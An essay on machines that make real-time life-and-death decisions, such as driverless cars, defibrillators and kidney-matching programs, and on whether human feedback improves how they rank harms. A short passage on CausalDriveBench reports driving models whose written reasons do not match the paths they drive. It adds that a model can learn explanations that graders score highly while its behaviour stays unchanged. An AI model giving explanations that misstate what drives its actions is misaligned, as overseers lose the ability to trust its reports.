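# Machines that make life-and-death decisions in real time, and whether human correction improves their moral judgement

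## What these machines decide and how people correct them

Driverless vehicles, implanted heart devices, hospital alert programs, organ-matching programs and medical chat assistants make or shape decisions on which lives depend. Many of these decisions must be made in real time, within milliseconds in a vehicle or minutes on a hospital ward, so a person can rarely check them first. Instead, people correct the systems before or after the event, changing them because they judge some behaviour wrong. This cycle of acting, assessing and changing is a feedback loop. A machine's moral judgement here means how it ranks harms, duties and people's claims when they conflict, whether or not it reasons in words. People disagree about whether human correction makes that ranking better or merely brings it closer to the views of the people doing the correcting.

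When a delivery van blocks a driverless taxi's view of the crossing at a junction, the taxi can wait or creep forward until its sensors have a clear view. Waiting is also a decision, and the software renews it several times a second. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), a technical account by the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a current figure of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to planned path. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers a little over two metres in that time.

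Doctors implant cardioverter-defibrillators in people at risk of sudden cardiac death. The device has seconds to end a lethal heart rhythm with an electric shock, but it can also shock a conscious person whose heart would have settled by itself. Healio (2016) reported that an expert panel advised waiting until a fast rhythm had lasted 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 intervals between beats, before treating patients who have the device as a precaution. In the single-centre study *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, doctors programmed the devices with a rule of this kind. When 30 of the last 40 intervals were shorter than 300 milliseconds, a rate above 200 beats a minute, the device started treatment after about nine seconds, beginning with bursts of pacing. Above 250 beats a minute the wait was shorter, because the patient's circulation could fail.

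The software also has to rule out false alarms. The devices in *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator* compared two electrical signals to spot a faulty lead, compared the shape of the beats with the patient's normal one, and rechecked the rhythm after charging, just before the shock. These checks are all arithmetic on timings and shapes. But a doctor who sets how many beats the device waits takes a position on which of two harms matters more, because a longer wait spares some patients a shock they did not need and leaves others longer in a rhythm that may kill them. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) studied the second harm.

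### From sensors to a path

An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions. Its software traditionally works in stages, starting with sensing. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, combines three kinds of sensor, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed through rain or fog. The software uses this data and a detailed map to build a list of objects with their positions, plus numerical summaries of whatever the list leaves out.

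The software then predicts what each road user may do over the next few seconds. For example, the van may pull away, or someone may step out from behind it. The planner generates possible paths for the vehicle and picks one. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a research model for driving, a path is a series of 64 points, ten per second, each with a position and a heading. The car follows the first stretch of its path while the software repeats the process with new data.

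Waymo adds a final stage in which a separate onboard program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Many newer systems merge the stages. In an end-to-end design, engineers train one network to turn sensor data directly into movement, with no hand-built list of objects in between. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that take this approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with its head start, so Waymo's judgement of rival designs deserves some caution.

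### How a weighted sum makes a moral choice

A classic planner gives each possible path a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest. To calculate the score, it multiplies the estimated probability of each bad event that might follow by a rating of its severity, then adds up the results. It usually adds terms for discomfort and delay as well.

In the mid-2010s, Samuel Greengard published a set of such scores in Communications of the ACM, taken from a Google patent filing about a car at a traffic light that has to move to see past another vehicle. A side-swipe by a truck scored 5,000, a rear-end collision 10,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and hitting a pedestrian 100,000. The filing is not evidence of the scores used by any car on the road, but its numbers fit the taxi behind the van well enough. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

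| Option | Possible event | Probability | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | Another car hits the taxi from behind | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Creep forward | The taxi hits a pedestrian | 1 in 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Creep forward | A truck side-swipes the taxi | 1 in 250 | 5,000 | 20 |

Staying has a total score of 100 and creeping forward has a total of 70, so the taxi picks the lower total and moves. If an engineer doubles the score for hitting a pedestrian, the total for creeping forward rises to 120 and the taxi stays, even though the street, the sensors and the predictions are the same. The decision changes at a pedestrian score of 160,000, which is sixteen times the score for a rear-end collision. A rear-end collision mostly endangers people inside vehicles, so the ratio between the two scores determines how much risk they must bear to spare someone on foot.

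Penalizing delay raises the same issue more uncomfortably, because it weighs passengers' time against the chance of injuring a pedestrian. With the doubled score, staying has a 20-point advantage. If the planner also adds a two-point penalty for every second of waiting, that advantage is gone after ten seconds, and the taxi moves forward if the wait is any longer. An engineer who rejects this trade-off can impose a strict priority, in which no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Waymo's final check works somewhat like this, since a blocked path stays blocked however much time it would save. But no moving car has a collision risk of exactly zero, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is enough to block a path.

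Automated vehicles make moral decisions in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, points out that even the distance a vehicle keeps from others involves deciding what counts as a fair distribution of risk among people in traffic. Companies routinely rank goals such as safety and efficiency, but seldom describe these rankings in moral terms. Lang Xianpeng, who heads autonomous driving research at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, told reporters that the company's system puts safety and comfort ahead of efficiency (42HOW, *LI Auto i8 Launches*, 2025). For example, he said, a car that has taken a wrong turn should correct its route safely and comfortably before trying to make up lost time.

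An end-to-end network learns its ranking in training, either from the human driving it imitates or from rewards and penalties in simulation, so no line of its code contains the number 100,000. Someone still decides how large the penalty for a near miss should be relative to the penalty for a hard brake, but that decision is harder to find afterwards.

### Driving models that write out reasons

Defibrillators and classic planners compare numbers and produce no explanation. Since 2025, driving models have appeared that generate a written reason before a path. They belong to a wider family that developers call vision-language-action models, because they link camera images, text and movement. In one example, *Alpamayo-R1*, the training sequence runs from images and past motion to a short causal explanation and then to the path, so that the explanation can influence the path. In road tests the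 whole sequence took 99 milliseconds.

That was a research result. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Alpamayo models as teacher models that developers would use to make smaller in-car systems, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". That summer NVIDIA released a model with 34 billion parameters, again for use as a teacher, critic and source of training labels. Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, is small enough to run on a car's own computer and writes reasons only when the situation calls for them. NVIDIA describes it as a foundation for developers, so it is not itself a public service. The driving software that NVIDIA announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is level 2 driver assistance, so a person at the wheel must supervise it throughout.

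Li Auto has gone further in releasing its model to the public. Its six-seat i8 and five-seat i6 come with the company's vision-language-action model as standard, according to its stock exchange filing. A second version began rolling out to nearly one million existing users on September 10, 2026, as Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reported. The screen shows drivers a reasoning process. Lang explained in 2025 that the model runs about ten times a second and the display shows only extracts, slowed down so people can read them. This system is also driver assistance under human supervision.

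As of early December 2026, models that write reasons before acting are in public use with a human driver in charge, but two developers of driverless taxis, Waymo and XPENG, keep written reasoning out of direct control. Waymo's system includes a language model, trained with Google's Gemini, and a slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists "rationales" among its outputs. Waymo says that such models are too slow for real-time control, so this one gives hints to a faster system that does the driving. XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, has removed the language step and describes its VLA 2.0 as going directly from vision to action. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026) reported in November that XPENG's robotaxis had begun carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxis share the technical base of VLA 2.0, according to ifanr's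 *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026), and XPENG plans a demonstration service in some areas by the end of the year.

The written reasons may not govern the driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about real street scenes. A typical question was whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four of the thirteen did worse than chance. The study also had models plan a new path for the changed conditions and compared it with a reference path. Across models, the accuracy of the answers did not correlate with the quality of the paths. Many paths either changed too much or stayed the same as in the original scene.

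With only ten driving models, only a strong correlation would have shown up. The cameras also still showed the original scene while the text described a different one, so it would be reasonable for a model that gives more weight to its cameras than to text to keep its path. The finding is still evidence against treating a fluent explanation as proof of how a model produced its path. Developers can train models to make their reasons and actions more consistent. In *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, raised the measured consistency between the two by 37%.

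### Five channels of correction

People can judge a system's outputs before its public release. Usually, a person compares two options and picks the better one. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, on many of these choices, then use its scores to guide the machine's training. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge applies this idea to driving. It grades written reasoning on a scale calibrated to human judgements, and developers use the grades as rewards and to select training examples. People review only a sample, and the program extends their judgements to far more cases that nobody checks, so its mistakes in those cases become part of the training.

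The second way people correct these machines is by responding while the decision is still open. A clinician accepts or dismisses a hospital alert. A remote assistant, who advises a driverless vehicle without steering it, may tell it which lane is open when its software cannot determine this. In supervised cars, the driver can take over. Li Auto measures the distance between takeovers, which rose from about 10 kilometres when the company first moved to end-to-end driving to about 200 kilometres by mid-2025. Lang said that some takeovers are prompted by a safety risk and others by discomfort, such as harsh braking. A takeover shows that the driver objected to the car's driving, but it takes further work to establish whether the driver was right.

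Incident review starts with a crash, a near miss or a complaint. Engineers reconstruct what the system sensed, predicted and chose, then change the software or its training data, as Waymo did after its cars drove past stopped school buses. A single incident can expose a fault that no rater thought to ask about, but engineers can learn little from it about how common the fault is.

Outcome feedback is a count of deaths, injuries and crashes, not opinions about particular choices. Tsui's figures for Waymo cover more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. The company counted 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, across three categories: airbag deployment, any injury, and serious injury or worse.

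Medicine has used this channel of correction for longer. The implanted defibrillators in *T-wave loop area from a pre-implant 12-lead ECG* generally detected ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous rhythm, after 1 to 2.5 seconds. The clinic chose more cautious settings in later years as recommendations changed, and much of that change came from trials that compared the results of different settings. Medical societies interpreted those results and issued 32 recommendations in 2015. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) updated the recommendations in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, and describe them as the consensus opinion of the writing group.

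Finally, regulators and courts can order a change or refuse permission to operate. This is the only one of the five channels that can bind a developer who disagrees. An order usually specifies the behaviour that has to stop, and the developer has to work out how to change the software. In the United States, a recall formally notifies the regulator that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect and describes the remedy, which may be a software update sent to every car in the fleet. XPENG needed official approval for its demonstration service and got it eleven months after launching the business.

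### Waymo's training cycle

Developers combine several of these channels. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such combination in unusual detail, though it is the company's own account. Waymo adapts one large model of the driving world to three jobs. The Driver produces paths, the Simulator produces artificial traffic, and the Critic assesses driving. These versions are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo uses them as teachers and trains smaller student models to reproduce what they do.

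The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver acts, the simulated traffic reacts, and the Driver receives a reward or a penalty for its action. Simulation lets the Driver practise on events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. One example from Waymo (2026) begins as a recording of a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues in camera and lidar images that the Simulator generates.

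The outer loop starts with driving logs from millions of miles a week. The Critic goes through them and flags behaviour that falls short, and riders and local communities report further cases. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, adds them to the training data and retrains the Driver. It runs the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix works. Finally, in a safety review, experts add their own judgement to the measurements. Waymo releases the new version to the fleet only if the review finds no unreasonable risk, and the logs from its driving are used in the next round.

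Most of the correction in this cycle is one program correcting another. People play a smaller part. Engineers tune the Critic and handle the most complex cases, riders and residents complain, and experts decide on release. The Critic therefore largely determines how harms are ranked, and Waymo tunes it for smooth progress and comfortable braking as well as safety and legal compliance. Waymo itself warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver would be "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains even with a good Critic, because the Driver, Simulator and Critic are all built from the same underlying model and may share its weaknesses. If the model represents a kind of harm poorly, the Simulator could fail to rehearse it and the Critic could fail to flag it on the road. Complaints, crash counts and regulators' findings come from outside the model, so they are more valuable than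 their number suggests.

### Four meanings of "improved judgement"

When a developer reports that correction has improved a system's judgement, the claim can mean that the system agrees more closely with people, complies better with the law, does less harm, or acts on better reasons. Human ratings and counts of human takeovers give evidence of agreement. Testers can assess compliance by comparing the system's conduct with written rules, and harm by using injury statistics. Reasons are the hardest to test, because a tester has to change the facts of a case and see whether the decision changes as it should.

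A system can improve on one of these while staying the same or getting worse on another. Passengers who dislike hard braking will teach a car to brake gently, which raises agreement whether or not anyone is safer. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear. Driving past would break no rule, but turning around may be a better way to avoid harm.

A machine can do less harm without changing how it ranks harms. Suppose the taxi behind the van gets a better sensor, which cuts the chance of hitting a pedestrian while creeping forward from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected harm of moving falls from 70 to 25 and fewer people get hurt, but every score in the table stays the same. Similarly, a defibrillator with a better waiting time may save its patient needless shocks, though it has no reasons for its decisions that could improve. And a driving model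 can learn to write explanations that human judges grade highly without changing the path it drives, as in the tests by Chembu and colleagues.

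## The view that machines should learn right and wrong from human judgements

Agreement with people is the easiest to measure of the four things a developer can mean by improved judgement. Some researchers also consider human verdicts the best material available for teaching a machine to rank harms. They would collect people's verdicts on particular cases and train the machine to give the verdicts people would give, including on cases that nobody has judged.

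Supporters of this view argue first that general rules fail. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, points out that programmers have precise mathematical frameworks for logic, probability and strategy, but no widely accepted one for ethics. A crude rule to maximize welfare, for instance, would let a doctor kill a patient with a minor illness and give the organs to people who would otherwise die. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson raised a more practical objection in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, where they thought it "extremely difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might ever face".

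People can still judge cases without a general rule. The Andersons accepted that nobody has produced a set of ethical principles that everyone endorses, but they expected most ethicists to agree on what is permissible in a particular situation. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that aggregated opinions could guide automated decisions "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles". They quote Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, who hoped in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that a system built on many people's views might be morally better than any one of those people, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate".

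Verdicts are also convenient. Researchers can gather them by the million, compare them, and gather them again when opinions change.

### Why automate moral decisions at all

People could avoid the problem by keeping moral decisions for themselves. Conitzer gives seven reasons why they often will not, without claiming that they outweigh the dangers. One is that some decisions must be made very quickly. If an accident happens right in front of a driverless car, the car can brake hard and endanger its occupants, or swerve and risk hitting a car alongside. A passenger who has not been watching the road can do little good by taking over at that moment.

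Another reason is that some problems have too many possible answers for anyone to read through. A kidney exchange program, for example, searches an enormous number of ways to match donors with patients. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but the program would have to draw up that list, which it cannot do well without some ranking of patients' claims. Conitzer also sees value in a policy fixed in advance, because auditors can test a program on many inputs and nobody can bribe it. His remaining reasons are the number of decisions, cost, the better predictions a machine may make about things such as a drug's effects, and the poor judgement of people who are tired, ill or personally involved.

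The reason for automating decisions affects how much harm can result. People who automate to save money or to handle large numbers of decisions can review a sample of them. When they automate for speed, Conitzer sees no inherent limit to the harm, because nobody can review the decision. A driverless taxi therefore needs a ranking of harms before it sets off. For now, he thinks learning from people is perhaps the most promising way to supply that ranking.

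### Principles learned from ethicists

Keats recounts in *Designing a Moral Machine* that, around the turn of the millennium, Susan Anderson asked her husband whether there was a way to rank competing moral obligations. Their answer relied on what ethicists call prima facie duties, each of which holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm.

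The Andersons used a learning program to work out the ranking of duties. They gave it a set of cases in which people had settled on the right action, and it searched for a general principle that would reproduce those verdicts. Anderson's *MedEthEx* (2006) describes an early version, an adviser for health workers facing ethical dilemmas. For one type of dilemma, with three duties and 18 possible cases, the program needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest.

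In 2010 the Andersons put a principle that a program had derived from example cases into a toddler-sized humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The robot has to balance the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it, and the patient's right to refuse. The principle is that a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

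An overseer, typically a doctor, gives the robot the figures it needs to apply the principle. These are the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, and matching figures for the benefit. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated. It issues a reminder once the principle favours doing so, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It might therefore only remind a patient who misses a vitamin pill, but would eventually e-mail the doctor about a missed heart drug.

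A doctor can read this principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network. The Andersons later built GenEth, a program that works out principles through dialogue with ethicists. They compared its judgements with those of ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test, and the ethicists agreed with it on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%.

The figure is high partly because the Andersons chose questions from narrow domains where they expected experts to agree. They believed that machines should make no autonomous decisions where experts disagree. A reminder robot can follow that advice by contacting a doctor, but a driverless taxi behind a parked van cannot, because waiting is also a decision. Medical advice remained the natural setting for this work. A later project, IEAI's *METHAD*, tested several learning methods for a system to advise doctors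 on ethical dilemmas in patient care.

### The Moral Machine and a vote by 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asked the public to decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when each of two options would kill a different group. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. The groups were made up from 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. The dilemmas also varied in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site recorded about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

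Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make the choice itself. They describe each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and the legality of the crossing. For each voter, the system estimates the 23 weights that best explain that voter's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, the car would use these averages to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

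The car would pick the outcome with the highest average score instead of holding a vote, which it would not have time for. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given their model of preferences, this outcome is always an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The car would use the system only as a last resort, when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

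To test the shortcut, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged list with a vote among the individual voters' models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This is evidence that averaging loses little information, but it doesn't show that the individual models were right about the voters, who had given only about 14 answers each. In a simulation with artificial voters and only ten features, the method found the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. They expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people.

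They were more worried about the features in the Moral Machine survey. It had respondents consider gender and profession, which many would exclude from a decision about who dies, and it left out probabilities and degrees of harm. A classic planner could not use the survey's weights directly, because respondents never compared a small chance of killing a pedestrian with a larger chance of a rear-end collision.

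### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Public judgements have a more modest use in kidney exchanges, which serve patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. An exchange finds groups of these patient-donor pairs who can swap donors, and its program usually looks for the set of swaps with the highest total weight. Committees tend to set the weights ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive them from public judgements instead.

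The researchers first asked 100 people which patient attributes should count and which should not. Respondents named age 80 times as an attribute that should count and 10 times as one that should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour followed (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9). The researchers then gave each of these three attributes two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair, giving 8,092 comparisons.

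To convert the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more often as the gap widens:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The study uses weights instead of scores, so the probability is A's weight divided by the sum of both weights. The two versions are equivalent if each score is the natural logarithm of the corresponding weight. Language model developers commonly train reward models with the same formula.

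Take two of the eight patients. Each profile appeared in seven pairs, so the 289 participants judged it 2,023 times.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, one drink a month, no other major health problem | 56.1% | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| Aged 30, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | −3.33 |

The model uses the eight weights that best fit all the answers together, with the most popular profile fixed at 1. The older patient's score is 0.67 higher, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.67)), or about 0.66. The model therefore predicts that about two in three people would give the kidney to the older patient.

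Suppose both patients have blood type B and donors of type A, and the only other patient in the pool has blood type A and a donor of type B. That third patient can swap with either of them but not both. The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, which is two, and then picks the two-transplant solution with the highest total weight. The third patient adds the same amount to both totals, so the 70-year-old gets the kidney, with a weight of 0.070 against 0.036. The program would make the same choice every time, even though a third of the public would be expected to disagree.

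Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they had no information about how many patients of one kind were worth one patient of another. The Bradley-Terry model cannot provide this, because it measures how reliably people prefer one patient, not how much more they think that patient's transplant matters. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the younger of two patients, the younger one gets a far larger weight. Noothigattu and colleagues called this arguably the main limitation of using the weights as measures of benefit.

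In simulations of five years of daily matching, the order of the weights mattered much more than their sizes. When the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. About 61.7% of pairs were matched with or without the public's priorities, but with them the most favoured profile was matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the change affected pairs whose blood types already made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using these weights in a real exchange. They said patients, donors and surgeons should have a say in a real exchange's priorities, and experts could explain, for example, the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

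### Correcting the machine's reasons

A comparison shows which option a person chose but not why. If someone prefers the 70-year-old, the reason might be the drinking, the cancer or both, and a program must infer which from many other answers. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a simulated robot that receives the reason directly.

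A robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water if the robot collides with them, and others fall in from the shore. At first the robot has no moral rules, so it passes a drowning person and continues its delivery. A moral judge (a person or a group) then tells it which duty it neglected (to rescue) and which fact gave rise to that duty (someone is in the water). The robot stores these as a rule that applies whenever that fact is true. It learns in the same way that it has a reason not to push past when someone is on the bridge.

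The two rules can conflict, for example when a person on the bridge stands between the robot and someone who is drowning. With no priority between the rules, the robot picks one at random. Suppose it decides not to push, and the judge replies that it should have carried out the rescue because someone was drowning. The robot already has that rule, so it ranks it above the one it followed and chooses rescue whenever the two conflict again. Separate neural networks turn duties into movements. One has learned to reach people in the water quickly, and another estimates the risk of a collision so that the robot can block dangerous steps.

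Dargasz tested the trained robot in 1,000 runs, and it completed every delivery. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of them. It also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which matched the number of runs in which it had detected a conflict between its duties. In these cases, the robot was following the judge's teaching to put rescue first.

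Anyone can inspect the robot's rules, find the one behind a bad decision and correct it with a single message. But the judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work with people who disagree or change their minds. The robot also learns to put rescue first even if the drowning person has little chance and the person on the bridge would almost certainly die. Dargasz defends this ranking only on the assumption that the judge cannot reliably estimate such chances.

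The judge counted it as a breach of duty to step onto the bridge while someone else was on it. The robot had the same reasons as the judge, in the same order, but it kept stepping onto occupied bridges. Its training penalized only pushing people, so that was all its collision network had learned to avoid.

### What language models learn from text

Researchers may not need to collect verdicts if a machine can learn moral judgement from existing writing. In an early attempt that Keats describes, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology trained a program on crowdsourced stories about going to the pharmacy. It learned to queue and pay, and in simulations it also learned to steal medicine when the need was urgent and money was short.

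Large language models learn from far more text. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of these models on Moral Machine dilemmas. They had between 270 million and a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most versions judged 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. For each of nine factors, such as age, legality and number of lives, Takemoto measured how much changing it shifted the model's choices. He then calculated the distance between these nine numbers and the corresponding averages for the survey's human participants.

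Larger models' judgements were closer to people's, but the gains from size were small. The distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. This is a problem for vehicles, because the small models that fit in a car gain the most from extra reasoning but have little time for it.

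Takemoto writes of more reliable moral judgement at scale, but he measured agreement with the average of people's survey answers. A model that gave less weight than the public to victims' social status would score worse, even if most ethicists thought its judgements were better. The survey's published results may also have been in some models' training text. Still, the study makes it plausible that models acquire a rough version of common moral opinion without developers intending it, and that later correction starts from there.

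### What if the majority is wrong?

An average of human judgements can reproduce an unjust view that most people hold. It can also override a reasonable minority view, a worry reflected in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023).

An invented example shows how this could happen under the voting scheme. Suppose 70 of 100 voters care only about the number of lives and 30 care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally, all with equal intensity. Averaging gives each life a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. If the car must hit either one person who is crossing legally or two who are not, the extra life outweighs legality and the car hits the person crossing legally. The 30 voters make up nearly a third of the electorate, but their view never decides a case in which lives and legality conflict.

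Averaging voters' judgements removes errors that differ from person to person, but it does not answer this objection because it preserves prejudices that most voters share. Those prejudices also look more authoritative once the individual errors are gone.

Supporters have better replies. Freedman and colleagues kept attributes such as race out of the comparisons, so their program could not learn to use them directly, though they acknowledge that subtler bias may remain. They also let the majority's preferences decide who received a kidney, but only where this did not reduce the number of transplants in a given round. The law overrides the voting scheme, and the scheme's designers hope to add ethical principles over time. The Moral Machine team would leave regulation to policy experts, who in their view should know what the public thinks but need not follow it.

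Another option is to choose the voters more carefully. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged which organizations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

These safeguards would prevent some of the worst results, but each relies on a standard that did not come from the votes, whether a law, a ban on using race, or a decision about who counts as a stakeholder. Human judgements can be used to rank harms within such limits, but someone has to justify the limits on other grounds.

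### What if people act differently from their answers?

Someone who clicks through 13 dilemmas on a website risks nothing, and may behave quite differently when driving. If so, a machine trained on surveys learns what people say they value, which may not be what they value in practice.

The Moral Machine team replies that it never wanted to copy drivers. A person in a crash acts on reflex, whereas engineers can program a car in advance to do what people would choose after calm thought. Conitzer's point about tired or self-interested decision-makers also supports teaching machines from people's considered opinions, when these are available, rather than from their worst moments.

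This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines should imitate conduct, but it doesn't show that people think carefully about their survey answers. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey took an average of seven minutes to complete it, and the researchers accept that people's moral judgements are inconsistent, even within one person. The Moral Machine also deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, which a good driver would usually try first. Some researchers have moved to more ordinary choices, such as whether a parent should run a red light to get a child to school. *NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes a pilot in which people watch such choices in virtual reality and rate them.

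More realistic questions should bring the answers closer to the decisions that vehicles really face, though the ratings still measure approval and not safety.

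## The view that law and public rules should fix the hard choices in advance

Schemes that learn from people's verdicts rely on limits set by other means, such as Freedman and colleagues' decision to keep race out of their kidney comparisons. Supporters of a second view would start with such limits. They want legislatures and regulators to decide how machines rank harms, and to publish the decision before the machines go on the road.

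Supporters of this view argue partly that companies lack the authority to make these choices. A company that programs a fleet has time to deliberate and decides for strangers who never agreed to its choice, whereas a driver who swerves in a panic decides in a fraction of a second and answers for it afterwards. A Mercedes representative once said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians'. That policy may help sell cars, but pedestrians had no say in it. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who conclude that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill".

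Another reason to set the rules by law is that a legislature can guarantee equal treatment whatever the survey results. The Moral Machine's respondents preferred to spare the young, but that preference does not give anyone permission to endanger the old. The result also depends on the questions asked. Hölzer cites a study by Bigman and Gray in which people could choose to treat everyone equally, and 61.1% preferred to treat all ages alike.

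People also need to know what the machines around them will do. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) argues that road users must be able to learn which principles a car follows and, as members of society, to accept those principles. A company that tunes its own penalty scores can change them overnight in a software update without telling anyone outside the company.

### Twenty rules from a German commission

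Germany's transport ministry put these arguments to a panel in 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The panel's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) set out 20 rules, most about ordinary matters such as licensing, data and handing control back to a driver. Under these rules, authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, and engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise.

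Under the Commission's rule, human life comes before animals and property if an accident is unavoidable. The Commission knew that this strict priority was crude. A car that hits a road tanker to spare one person may cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid could endanger a whole city. The Commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it with existing technology and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

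The ninth rule, the one that people quote, forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

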